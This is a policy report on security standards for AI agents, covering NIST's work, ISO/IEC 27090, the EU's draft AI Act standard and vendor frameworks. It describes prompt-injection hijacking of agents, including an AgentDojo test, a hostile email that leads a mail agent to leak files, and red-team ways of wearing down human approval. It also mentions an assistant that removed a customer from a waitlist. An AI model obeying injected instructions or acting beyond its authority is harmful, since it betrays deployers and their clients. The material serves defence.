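In January 2026 CAISI published its request for information on agent security. It limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and to risks that come from having a model in the system. It excluded ordinary software flaws and chatbots that only answer questions. Respondents had until 9 March, and NIST told them in advance that it would post their comments online unedited. The Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive replies.

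Riggs and colleagues published NIST's summary of the responses in May. Respondents widely agreed that security worries were holding back the use of agents. They wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards. NIST had suggested in its request that poor security might slow adoption, so it is not surprising that many respondents said the same.

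CAISI launched a larger programme on 17 February, three weeks before the deadline for replies, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative supports industry-led standards, community-maintained open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. Besides security, its stated aims include wide adoption and American dominance of the technology.

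According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), CAISI's staff hold technical meetings and look for gaps in existing standards, then write voluntary guidelines to inform the companies and communities that write the standards. CAISI has not proposed to write a binding standard for agents. The National Science Foundation funds work on open-source software, including agent protocols. If this works, deployers will mostly receive the results inside the products they buy.

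NIST began researching agents before the initiative. In January 2025 its staff published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests with AgentDojo, a public test suite. The agent in these tests carries out routine tasks, such as handling mail or bank payments, using data that contains hidden instructions meant to divert it. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against NIST's agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then developed attacks specifically for this agent, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. When the testers repeated attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

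That model is now two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But a deployer reading a vendor's test results should still ask how many times the testers tried each attack. Results from a single attempt understate the danger, because an outsider can email the accounting firm as often as they like.

### Giving an agent its own identity

NIST's work on identity has come closest to something a deployer can use. On 5 February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products, published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They propose a project on agents inside an organisation that can control both the agents and the systems they use. It would leave agents from untrusted outsiders to a later project.

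The paper lists existing standards that might suit agents. One is OAuth, which MCP already uses and which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The centre would test combinations of these standards in its laboratories and publish a practice guide detailing a working example.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In November, nine months after the paper came out, the project was still "planned".

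In the meantime, the team has given advice in blog posts. NIST's *Back to the Future*, from 27 August, draws on the comments to describe mistakes deployers are making. People share their passwords with agents, and then nobody can tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. Developers give agents keys that work for months, and anyone who finds such a key in a log or configuration file can use it. Agents also run under a user's account on a local computer, with all of that user's access.

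The post raises the same concern as Anthropic about consent fatigue. It compares an agent that keeps asking for permission to an attacker who sends login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. An agent may also ask the user for more information during a task, and if the user replies with a password, the agent can impersonate them.

With the standards that the post recommends, the accounting firm could handle the hostile email as follows.

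1. The firm registers the mail agent under an identity of its own, linked to the employee it works for.
2. The employee asks for a summary. The firm's authorisation server issues a token that lets the agent read that employee's mailbox for a few minutes and do nothing else.
3. The agent reads the mail, including the hidden instruction, and the model requests a message to the outsider.
4. The mail server refuses, because the token does not cover sending.
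5. The log shows that the agent, acting for that employee, tried to send a message.

An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession would tie the token to a secret key held by the agent, so a thief could not use a copied token without the key.

This arrangement is much weaker if the firm wants the agent to answer clients, because the token must then permit sending. A reader commented under NIST's post on the general problem that permissions limit what an agent can reach, but not how it uses that access. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more specific permissions, perhaps for one message to one address, but someone still has to choose the address before the agent reads anything hostile.

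Booth and three co-authors continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Posts like these need no formal comment period, so the team can publish what it has learned long before the practice guide exists. However, they lack the tested configurations that would make the guide worth waiting for.

### The ten incident practices

In October 2026, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a short document that had not gone through the long process used for the overlays. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages.

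| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Put technical controls in place; get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitoring itself |
| Respond | Collect and keep evidence; contain the agent and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

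The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks, but they say the practices may also apply to deployers. Much of the advice on technical controls would suit either group, such as limiting an agent's access to what its task needs, allowing network connections only to approved addresses, and building a way to stop the agent quickly. The agencies also advise designing security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

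The document covers a narrower range of incidents than its title suggests. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits. A footnote treats actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed them. The accounting firm's loss of tax files would therefore not count as a control incident. The Australian assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list probably would, if the change was significant enough. Limits on access help in both cases, but the document is a poor starting point for a deployer who wants guidance on hostile emails.

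The agencies have not explained how they finished so quickly, but the text and its background suggest several reasons. One is that they reused a lot of existing work. The practices refer throughout to the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to managing security risk, and to NIST's guidance on incident response. For instance, the advice on limiting access cites the framework's entry on permissions.

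NIST had also already gathered opinions at a workshop on 14 May, held in response to a federal directive. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended. NIST published the workshop's findings on 2 November, after the practices had come out. For the overlays, NIST has held a workshop and collected comments on an outline, but it has not yet published the drafts.

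The most important reason is probably that the practices are much less precise than the overlay. The agencies could recommend least privilege in one sentence and leave each organisation to work out the details. For the same principle, the overlay has to specify the life-cycle stages, the assumptions about existing controls and the attacks it addresses, in wording that assessors can apply to very different organisations. A mistake in the overlay could cause many agencies to spend money on the wrong safeguard. The October document is version 1.0 of voluntary advice, and its details are expected to change as new technical solutions appear.

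The workshop report leaves several tasks for later, including updating NIST's incident-response guidelines and dividing responsibility more clearly among developers, deployers and users. The accounting firm needs that division before it buys an agent, because evidence of a leak could be split between the firm's mail server and the vendor's harness. NIST has not yet settled who should preserve which part.

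## How ISO and the European bodies write standards for AI security

ISO's member countries approve its standards by vote, whereas NIST's own staff decide when a NIST document is final. Each member country has one national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, and these bodies must approve a proposed standard at several points. ISO/IEC 27090, the guidance on security threats to AI systems, took from 2022 until October 2026. IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's partner for standards on information technology.

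In Europe, a joint committee is writing a cybersecurity standard to support the EU's AI Act, and that draft is also late. An OWASP project says it supplied text for both documents.

### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC set out the current procedure in their joint Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026). Countries that want to take an active part in a committee join it as participating members (P-members), and others can observe.

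| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or another authorised party proposes a project | Two-thirds of the P-members that vote; at least four or five must also supply experts | 12-week vote, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | A working group of experts writes a working draft | The working group, by consensus | No fixed period |
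| Committee | Members comment on one or more committee drafts | The chair, who judges whether the P-members have reached consensus | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and comment on an enquiry draft | All national bodies | 12 weeks |
| Approval | National bodies vote on a final draft | All national bodies | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The central offices correct errors and publish | No further vote | 6 weeks |

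According to ISO, members of a working group act as independent experts, not national delegates. National bodies vote at the later stages, so an expert who loses an argument in the group can raise it again through a country's comments.

Under these rules, consensus means general agreement and the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with a stake in the standard, but it does not require unanimity. If someone keeps objecting, the chair has to hear them and try to resolve the objection, but can go ahead if that fails.

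An enquiry draft or final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Suppose 50 national bodies vote, including 30 P-members, of whom 21 vote yes and nine vote no. The draft has 70% of the P-members' votes, and the nine votes against are only 18% of all votes. Four more objections from countries outside the committee would bring the votes against to 13, or 26%, and the draft would fail.

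A committee therefore has good reason to settle objections before a vote, and this seems to take most of the time. If every draft passed first time, the votes and comment periods would take only 38 weeks. But the committee has to respond to every comment, and it may go through several drafts before the chair judges that there is consensus. At the enquiry stage, each national body also consults people in its country.

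### Four years for ISO/IEC 27090

Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a guide by the consultancy IsecT. Genorma's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC CD 27090*, lists 21 March 2024 as the date comments on the committee draft closed. The enquiry draft followed in April 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) invited comments from the German public until 9 July.

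The Serbian standards body, ISS, publishes copies of ISO's project records, including those for ISO/IEC 27090. The enquiry vote had closed by 10 July 2025, when the project was at stage 40.60 (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 27090*; ISO, *Stage codes*). The final draft entered the approval stage on 12 March 2026 (ISS, *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090*), and the standard was published on 14 October (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026).

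The longest waits came between votes. After comments on the committee draft closed, the committee took about a year to produce an enquiry draft. It then took 35 weeks to go from the enquiry vote to a final draft. The current Directives allow the secretariat 16 weeks for that step.

ISO and IEC now automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months. This deadline can be extended once, by up to 12 months. ISO/IEC 27090, which began under earlier rules, took between 38 and 50 months to reach that stage, depending on when in 2022 the work started. A project moving at the same pace today would need the extension and might still miss the extended deadline, unless part of that time was preliminary study, which does not count toward the limit.

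Nobody can make technical changes to a standard once its final draft is out for a vote. After that, new findings about attacks can be added only through an amendment or a new edition, and both need further drafting and votes. ISO and IEC also issue corrections, but only for errors and ambiguities, never to update outdated information. A committee has to review a first edition within five years and may start a revision sooner.

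Committees can meet urgent needs faster by issuing a Publicly Available Specification, which requires a single eight-week vote and a simple majority of the P-members voting. They can also use this route to adopt a document that another organisation has already published, so ISO could in principle adopt a text like OWASP's Agentic Top 10 in a few months. The result would carry ISO's name but lack the broad national agreement behind a full standard, and it could remain a Publicly Available Specification for no more than six years.

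### What the standard covers

ISO/IEC 27090 is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems. According to ISO27001security, it covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. The threats include poisoned data and models, inputs that mislead a model, theft of a model, attempts to recover its training data, and prompt injection. Annexes match the attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk.

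None of the main clauses or annexes of ISO/IEC 27090 is about agents. AgenticRail's *SC 27 Security Evidence Brief* argues that the final draft treats prompt injection as a threat within a single request and leaves out attacks on sequences of actions. AgenticRail is promoting its own mechanism to fill that gap, so it has an interest in finding a gap. But its account fits the list of clauses and the dates, since OWASP's Agentic Top 10 came out five months after the enquiry vote on the standard closed.

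The standard covers the hostile email to the accounting firm's mail agent as a case of prompt injection. But it gives each threat only about a page, which leaves little room to discuss which tools the agent should have or when a person should approve its actions.

The scope also seems to have narrowed during drafting. The committee draft covered "security threats and failures" in AI systems, while the published standard covers "threats and compromises" specific to them. ISO27001security criticises the standard for focusing on deliberate attacks and largely disregarding bugs, design flaws and insiders. The standard probably wouldn't cover the incident in which the Australian assistant removed a customer from a gym's waiting list, because nobody had attacked the assistant.

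ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, written when the standard was still a final draft, is fairly sympathetic to the people who drafted it. The post points out that AI risks and controls change daily, while an ISO standard takes three years or more to prepare. A standard published earlier might have been just as dated by now, but the committee could at least have begun revising it.

### Guidance and certificates

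ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a firm cannot get a certificate for following it. ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for the recommendations that make up guidance. A firm that considers a recommendation and decides against it has not broken any rule.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which it governs AI. Organisations can be certified against these requirements. Each organisation assesses its own risks and chooses its own controls, but has to justify leaving out any control on the standard's reference list.

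An auditor assessing the accounting firm could therefore ask whether it had considered the risk of the mail agent leaking client files and then done what it decided to do. The standard does not forbid giving a mail agent access to tax records, so a firm could pass the audit with a poor decision if it had made and documented that decision properly.

A firm could use ISO/IEC 27090 to find suitable safeguards and include them in its ISO/IEC 42001 management system. The auditor would then have a reason to check them, though the certificate would still be for ISO/IEC 42001.

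### A harmonised standard for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The Act leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A company can comply in some other way, but then has to demonstrate that it meets the requirements.

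CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write the standards for the AI Act through their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, lists two Commission mandates, M/593 and M/613. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies from 34 countries, including some outside the EU, such as the UK. They must adopt a finished European standard unchanged, whereas ISO's members may choose whether to adopt an ISO standard. Many of JTC 21's experts come from companies, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to help a wider range of groups take part.

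CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* (2026) sets out a sequence of tasks for the provider of an AI system: describe the system's circumstances, identify its vulnerabilities and threats, decide which risks matter, select measures, test them and document the results. The measures address data poisoning, model poisoning, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. For each of these problems, the draft includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve an attack, and to limit its effects. The draft is also meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough, which would make the standard easier to assess than ISO/IEC 27090.

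This draft also has little on agents. According to its contents list, the five problems take up about eleven pages and threats to generative AI about one, and no clause covers agents. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and some of its advice on misleading inputs may apply to both, but conventional cybersecurity is outside its scope. The permission limit that would have stopped the hostile email is mostly ordinary access control, so an engineer would probably have to look for it in another standard.

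Under the draft, providers can also replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable for their kind of system with an alternative, if they justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible when defences are immature, but a provider could use it to avoid an expensive measure. The accounting firm's mail agent would probably not count as high-risk, though its supplier could follow the standard voluntarily.

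### Delays and the current timetable

DIN dates the start of the European project to 5 November 2024, but at least part of the text already existed by then. According to van der Veer (2025), in a message to OWASP's board titled *OWASP's role in standardization*, a version approved by the working group went to the Commission and the EU countries for consultation on 7 February 2025.

The formal enquiry began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its deadline of 27 August 2025. DIN (2026) then took comments from the German public until 15 July. iTeh Standards lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date, which would leave six months after the German consultation to deal with comments, hold any further vote and publish. The January date looks optimistic, because the ISO committee needed eight months just to turn its enquiry draft into a final draft.

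Even after publication, the standard would give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were not ready.

### ETSI's separate baseline

ETSI, the third European standards body, works mainly on telecommunications but finished a text on AI security much sooner. In April 2025 it published TS 104 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and later turned it into a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI had a head start because the UK government had issued a voluntary code of practice with much the same content in January 2025.

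The baseline has 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal. One requirement that suits agents particularly well is that developers and operators give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and assess the risks of granting them. The accounting firm could apply this to its mail agent immediately, which would remove the agent's access to tax files.

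However, following ETSI's baseline does not give a system the AI Act's presumption of conformity. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the Act's high-risk requirements.

### How OWASP's text reached the formal committees

The OWASP AI Exchange, a separate project from the one that produces the top-ten lists, maintains a free guide to AI security that is now 384 pages long. The project says the guide helped shape both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft standard for the AI Act. It planned to influence standards from early on, and its *AI Exchange Charter* gives its position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards".

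Its founder, Rob van der Veer, is chief AI officer at Software Improvement Group. He first brought the material to JTC 21 as a representative of the Netherlands in working group 5, which is writing prEN 18282. According to a message from van der Veer (2024) to OWASP's board, in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, OWASP applied for liaison status with CEN and CENELEC in January 2024, and the member countries approved it in a six-week vote. The status costs about $700 a year per working group and lets OWASP see working documents, contribute text and attend meetings. In July, van der Veer was still waiting for CEN and CENELEC to confirm that they had received OWASP's signature.

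Liaison status changed how participants regarded the text. Some had questioned OWASP's standing because it is not an official standards body. Van der Veer expected them to treat the material as input from a recognised partner, and no longer as something he and his team had prepared. He also told the board that the role would help OWASP's brand.

OWASP's route to ISO/IEC 27090 went through the same European group, which coordinated with ISO on that standard. AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* lists a CEN work item called "Contributions towards ISO/IEC 27090". Van der Veer also had a more direct route. OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us* describes him as a member of the ISO working group and the lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, a standard on the life cycle of AI systems that ISO/IEC 27090 draws on. OWASP has since set up a group to build formal ties with ISO, according to *ISO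 Liaison Working Group*. Under ISO's rules, a liaison organisation can comment on drafts but cannot vote.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* puts OWASP's contribution at 70 pages for ISO/IEC 27090 and 50 for the AI Act standard. But the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090 was only 46 pages long, according to DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025). Even if the committee had used no other source, it would have had to cut or condense much of OWASP's text.

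The European claim is harder to check. In slides from 2024, van der Veer says that JTC 21 adopted OWASP content verbatim, but the committee could have rewritten much of the text in the fifteen months between the consultation of February 2025 and the enquiry draft of May 2026. OWASP AI Exchange seems to have stayed involved, since it credits one contributor with reviewing the AI Act standard in the summer of 2026.

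Nearly all of this evidence comes from OWASP. Its account can't be checked against the public records of the two standards, which list the responsible committees but not the people who supplied text. The European draft takes its definition of data poisoning, with small changes, from the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 27090, but this doesn't prove that OWASP wrote the definition. A lack of credit to OWASP would be little evidence against its account, because anyone may use the AI Exchange's text without attribution.

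Comparing OWASP's 2024 guide line by line with the successive drafts could show how much of it the committees used, but the drafts must be bought, and DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) starts at €233.60. OWASP's participation is well supported because the roles, dates and work items fit together, but so far the only evidence for the extent of its influence is OWASP's own account. If the OWASP guide and ISO/IEC 27090 give the same advice, deployers should not count it as two independent opinions, because some of the same people worked on both.

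## Security rules written by vendors and industry coalitions

Vendors also write rules for agents, and they don't need a vote of national standards bodies. Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each publish a framework on their own authority, while coalitions need their member companies to agree. A small group of maintainers decides what goes into MCP. An agent-insurance start-up owns AIUC-1, a standard against which auditors can certify an agent.

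### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the shortest of the company frameworks. It names three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent may have any two of these within one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta took the idea from a similar policy for the Chromium browser and from Simon Willison's writing on the same three dangers.

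The accounting firm's mail agent has all three properties, since it reads strangers' mail (A), can open client files (B) and can send messages (C). The firm could remove any one of them. Without A, the agent would read mail only from trusted senders, but an attacker who had taken over a client's account could still reach it. Without B, it would have no client files to leak, but it would be of little use to an accountant. Most firms would probably remove C, which would let the agent write summaries and drafts but send messages only to trusted recipients or after an employee had checked them.

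An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because whatever the agent read on the web is still in the model's input.

Meta writes that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of risks. This is fair when software blocks a capability, but less so when a person's approval replaces the block. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. The rule also doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. The Australian gym assistant may well have satisfied the rule, since nobody has suggested that it read anything hostile before it removed another customer from the waiting list.

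Meta recommends its own Llama protection tools alongside the rule, including a classifier that detects prompt injections. But the rule also restricts Meta's products. Meta calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all language models, and concedes that some popular uses, such as agents that run in the background, will be hard to fit within the rule.

### Google's policy engine

Google's rules for agents extend its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) sets out three principles: an agent must have well-defined human controllers, its powers must have limits, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning. The limits go further than ordinary least privilege, because an agent's permissions should fit the request it is working on. For example, a general assistant should lose the ability to delete files during a creative-writing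 task.

A policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, enforces the limits. It intercepts each action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In one example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. Rules can also depend on what the agent has just done. If the agent has just processed data from a known suspicious source, the engine might stop it from emailing outsiders unless the user approves.

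That last rule would not cover a stranger's first email to the accounting firm, because the sender is not a *known* suspicious source. If the firm treated every outside sender as suspicious, the agent would have to ask before almost every reply to a client. Díaz and colleagues admit that reading a document and then sending an email is sometimes what the user wants and sometimes theft, and that it is hard to tell the two apart with a simple rule. They therefore add a second layer that uses models to look for signs of attack, since models can take context into account, although attackers can fool them.

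The advice matches Google's products closely. Google Cloud (2025) lists services and settings for individual SAIF controls, and suggests Gemini as the model that watches for attacks and Apigee as the gateway. However, Díaz and colleagues call model-based defences inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions, which weakens the case for buying Gemini for this purpose.

Google Cloud also advises against giving agents service accounts with broad access. It recommends that the agent pass the user's own identity and permissions to every tool, so that the agent can never open a file the user isn't allowed to see. However, this would not have protected the accounting firm if the employee who asked for the summary had access to the tax files. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

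### Amazon's scoping matrix

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sorts agents by how much freedom they have. It separates agency, the range of actions open to an agent, from autonomy, the degree to which it acts without a person. A deployer places its agent in one of four scopes, then looks up the controls for that scope under six headings, which include identity, logging and the protection of data and memory. AWS illustrates the scopes with an agent that books meetings, and the mail agent can be classified the same way.

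| Scope | AWS's calendar agent | The accounting firm's mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1: No agency | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting | Summarises mail and cannot send any |
| 2: Prescribed agency | Proposes a time and books it once the user approves | Drafts a reply and sends it once an employee approves |
| 3: Supervised agency | Chooses a time and books it when the user asks for a meeting | Answers clients by itself when an employee asks it to clear the inbox |
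| 4: Full agency | Learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet, and books a time | Answers each message on arrival, without any request |

At scope 1, the hostile email can do little more than corrupt a summary. At scope 2, the outcome depends on how carefully an employee reads the message before approving it. From scope 3 upwards, nobody has to approve the message, and AWS calls for the agent to have its own authenticated identity, a full log of its actions, and sandboxed tools. At scope 4, AWS also calls for automated containment when the agent behaves abnormally.

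Although AWS defines agency and autonomy separately, its four scopes raise both together. An agent that sorts mail into folders without asking has very little agency but a lot of autonomy, and fits none of the scopes well. A cautious firm would probably treat it as scope 3 and pay for controls the agent doesn't need.

AWS also replied to NIST's request for information on agent security. Its *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the reply, in which AWS argues that security should start with fixed controls outside the agent. AWS calls these the "security box". AWS lists the architectural parts a deployer needs, such as isolated computing, identity management and control over tools, and names a Bedrock or AgentCore feature for each. This is convenient for AWS customers, but deployers on another cloud have to find the equivalents themselves.

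AWS sells Guardrails, which uses classifiers to look for prompt injections, but its advice presents the product only as a complement to the outer controls. AWS also recommends that people decide on high-consequence actions at first. The deployer records the agent's recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome. If the record is good, the deployer gives the agent more freedom, one type of operation at a time.

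This is a sensible way to learn whether an agent does its job well, but a poor test of its resistance to attack, because the mail agent could write a thousand good replies and then obey the first hostile email. AWS partly allows for this by keeping some limits permanent where an action's consequences would be unacceptable. Limits on sending out tax files should probably be permanent for this reason.

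### Microsoft's taxonomy of failures

Microsoft publishes a list of the ways AI agents fail. Its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) traces this work back to a 2020 project with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and 11 others. That project became MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks. The first version of the list, from April 2025, relied largely on interviews and threat modelling. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) introduced the second version in June 2026, after the company's AI Red Team had spent 12 months attacking deployed agents.

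That experience led Microsoft to add seven failures. Some, such as goal hijacking and supply chain compromise, closely resemble entries in OWASP's Agentic Top 10. Others are more specific. A visual attack uses on-screen text that a person would not notice to mislead an agent that operates the computer through its windows and buttons. In session context contamination, an attacker plants material early in a long session to influence later steps, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

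Deployers should ask whether each failure can occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether an existing control would detect or prevent it. Microsoft calls the taxonomy a threat modelling tool and "not a compliance checklist".

For the accounting firm, the most useful finding is that Microsoft's testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other weakness. They wore people down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too small to need review. Microsoft therefore recommends building the approval message from the tool call rather than from the agent's description of it. An employee would then see that the agent was about to send three tax files to an unfamiliar address, even if the hijacked model had described this as a reply to an invoice question.

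Microsoft reports these findings as "very high frequency" or "high frequency", without giving counts. It also says the tests disproved some of the first version's predictions, but doesn't identify them in its announcement. Still, Microsoft sells agents, so it has little to gain from telling customers that human approval often fails.

### Coalitions of competing companies

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others launched the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in July 2024. OASIS Open, a non-profit standards organisation, hosts it, and staff from the member companies write its guidance in working groups. Google also gave CoSAI the data behind SAIF in September 2025. AWS reports that CoSAI and OWASP have both referred to an earlier version of its scoping matrix.

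CoSAI's principles, published in July 2025, require agents to be human-governed and accountable, bounded and resilient, and transparent and verifiable. These are close to the three principles Google had published two months earlier. Google may have influenced the text, or the members may have agreed on basics that are hard to dispute.

A newer group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, wants companies to share their defences as open-source software. Kerravala (2026) reports in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* that the alliance introduced its SAFE guidelines and a set of open agent-security tools at the Black Hat conference in August. Open tools let a deployer examine how a defence works, though a small accounting firm is unlikely to employ anyone who could do this. Kerravala also lists lower token costs as a benefit, which is more a commercial argument than a security one. Nvidia promotes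 the alliance on its company blog and would benefit commercially from its success, because many firms run open models on Nvidia chips.

### TRACE and evidence of what ran

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is a specification for proving how an agent ran. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, gave it to the Linux Foundation on 25 August 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as co-developers, but TII (2026) describes Microsoft only as a supporter.

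According to Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026), OPAQUE argues that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force while a system was running. TRACE uses hardware to produce that proof.

1. The agent runs on a chip that encrypts its memory, so that even the cloud provider's administrators cannot read it.
2. The chip measures the software it is running and signs the result with a key that the software can't read. This is called attestation.
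3. TRACE combines this evidence with details of the model, the tools, the classification of the data and the policies that applied. The result is a Trust Record.
4. A client or auditor checks the signatures without having to take the deployer's word for any of this.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* compares the record to a tamper-resistant receipt. A record can be genuine even if the decision it documents was bad. If the accounting firm's policy let the mail agent send any file to any address, a valid Trust Record could show that the agent followed the policy when it sent out the tax files. The record would help the firm investigate but would not have stopped the message.

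TRACE closely matches its contributors' products. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, and AMD and Intel make chips that support it. AMD said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that TRACE builds on the "hardware-attested foundation" of its own encryption technology. But OPAQUE has given up sole control. CoSAI now hosts the technical work, and TRACE combines six existing standards, so competitors with suitable chips can build compatible tools.

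### MCP's authorisation rules and who decides them

Most deployers encounter MCP's rules as behaviour built into products. Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024 without any rules on authorisation, and three revisions in 2025 added much of what was missing.

- The revision of 26 March adopted the OAuth standard for servers that agents reach over the web. It had an MCP server act as its own authorisation server, issuing tokens as well as checking them, which was awkward for companies that already had a central login system.
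- The revision of 18 June left the MCP server with only the job of checking tokens. An agent now has to name the server for which it wants a token, and a server must reject tokens meant for another.
- The revision of 25 November let a server tell an agent that it needs a further permission, so that the agent can ask for it at that point. It also gave developers a simpler way to identify an agent to a login system that has no record of it.

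Suppose the accounting firm's agent also uses a calendar add-on from a developer the firm doesn't know. Under the June rules, the mail server would reject the token issued for the add-on, so a malicious add-on could not use it to read the firm's mail. Under the November rules, the agent could start with permission to read mail and request permission to send only when it had a reply to send. The hostile email could also trigger that request, and the employee would then have to notice that a summary doesn't require permission to send.

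All three revisions left authorisation optional. They also exempted MCP servers that run on the user's own computer, which usually take their credentials from that computer's settings.

Anyone can propose a change to MCP. A group of core maintainers accepts or rejects it, and the lead maintainers can veto their decision. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the Linux Foundation. The fund's board controls budgets and membership, while the maintainers keep control of the technical specification.

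Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that MCP covers how an agent finds a tool, calls it and handles the response, but has no step that decides whether a particular call should go ahead. Better tokens do not close this gap. More than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded in Microsoft's tests. Microsoft proposes a separate layer to check each call, and develops one in its Agent Governance Toolkit.

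### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is meant to make such checks work the same way across products. The ACS project launched it on 27 May 2026 and named two coordinators from Zenity: Michael Bargury, the company's chief technology officer and a co-creator of the standard, and Rock Lambros, its director of AI standards. Both had already worked on OWASP's top-ten lists. OWASP announced on 2 September that the project had donated the standard to it.

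The ACS text seems to have started at OWASP. The *Agent Observability Standard* from OWASP has the same three parts, and its opening sentences are almost identical to those of an early ACS page.

The central idea is the hook, a point at which the harness pauses for a separate program to make a decision. ACS calls this program the Guardian Agent. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that the makers of Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and other coding agents had developed hooks independently. With a common format, a deployer could write one policy and apply it to agents from several suppliers.

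The draft text of the Agent Control Standard (ACS) defines 16 hooks. An agent must support at least six, covering the start and end of a session, the incoming message or trigger, each tool request, each tool result and the agent's response. The standard only recommends hooks for stored memories and retrieved documents. It also describes detailed activity logs in common formats and a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources, but both are optional. A product can therefore comply with the core of ACS without showing the deployer what it contains.

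A policy check on the hostile email would run like this.

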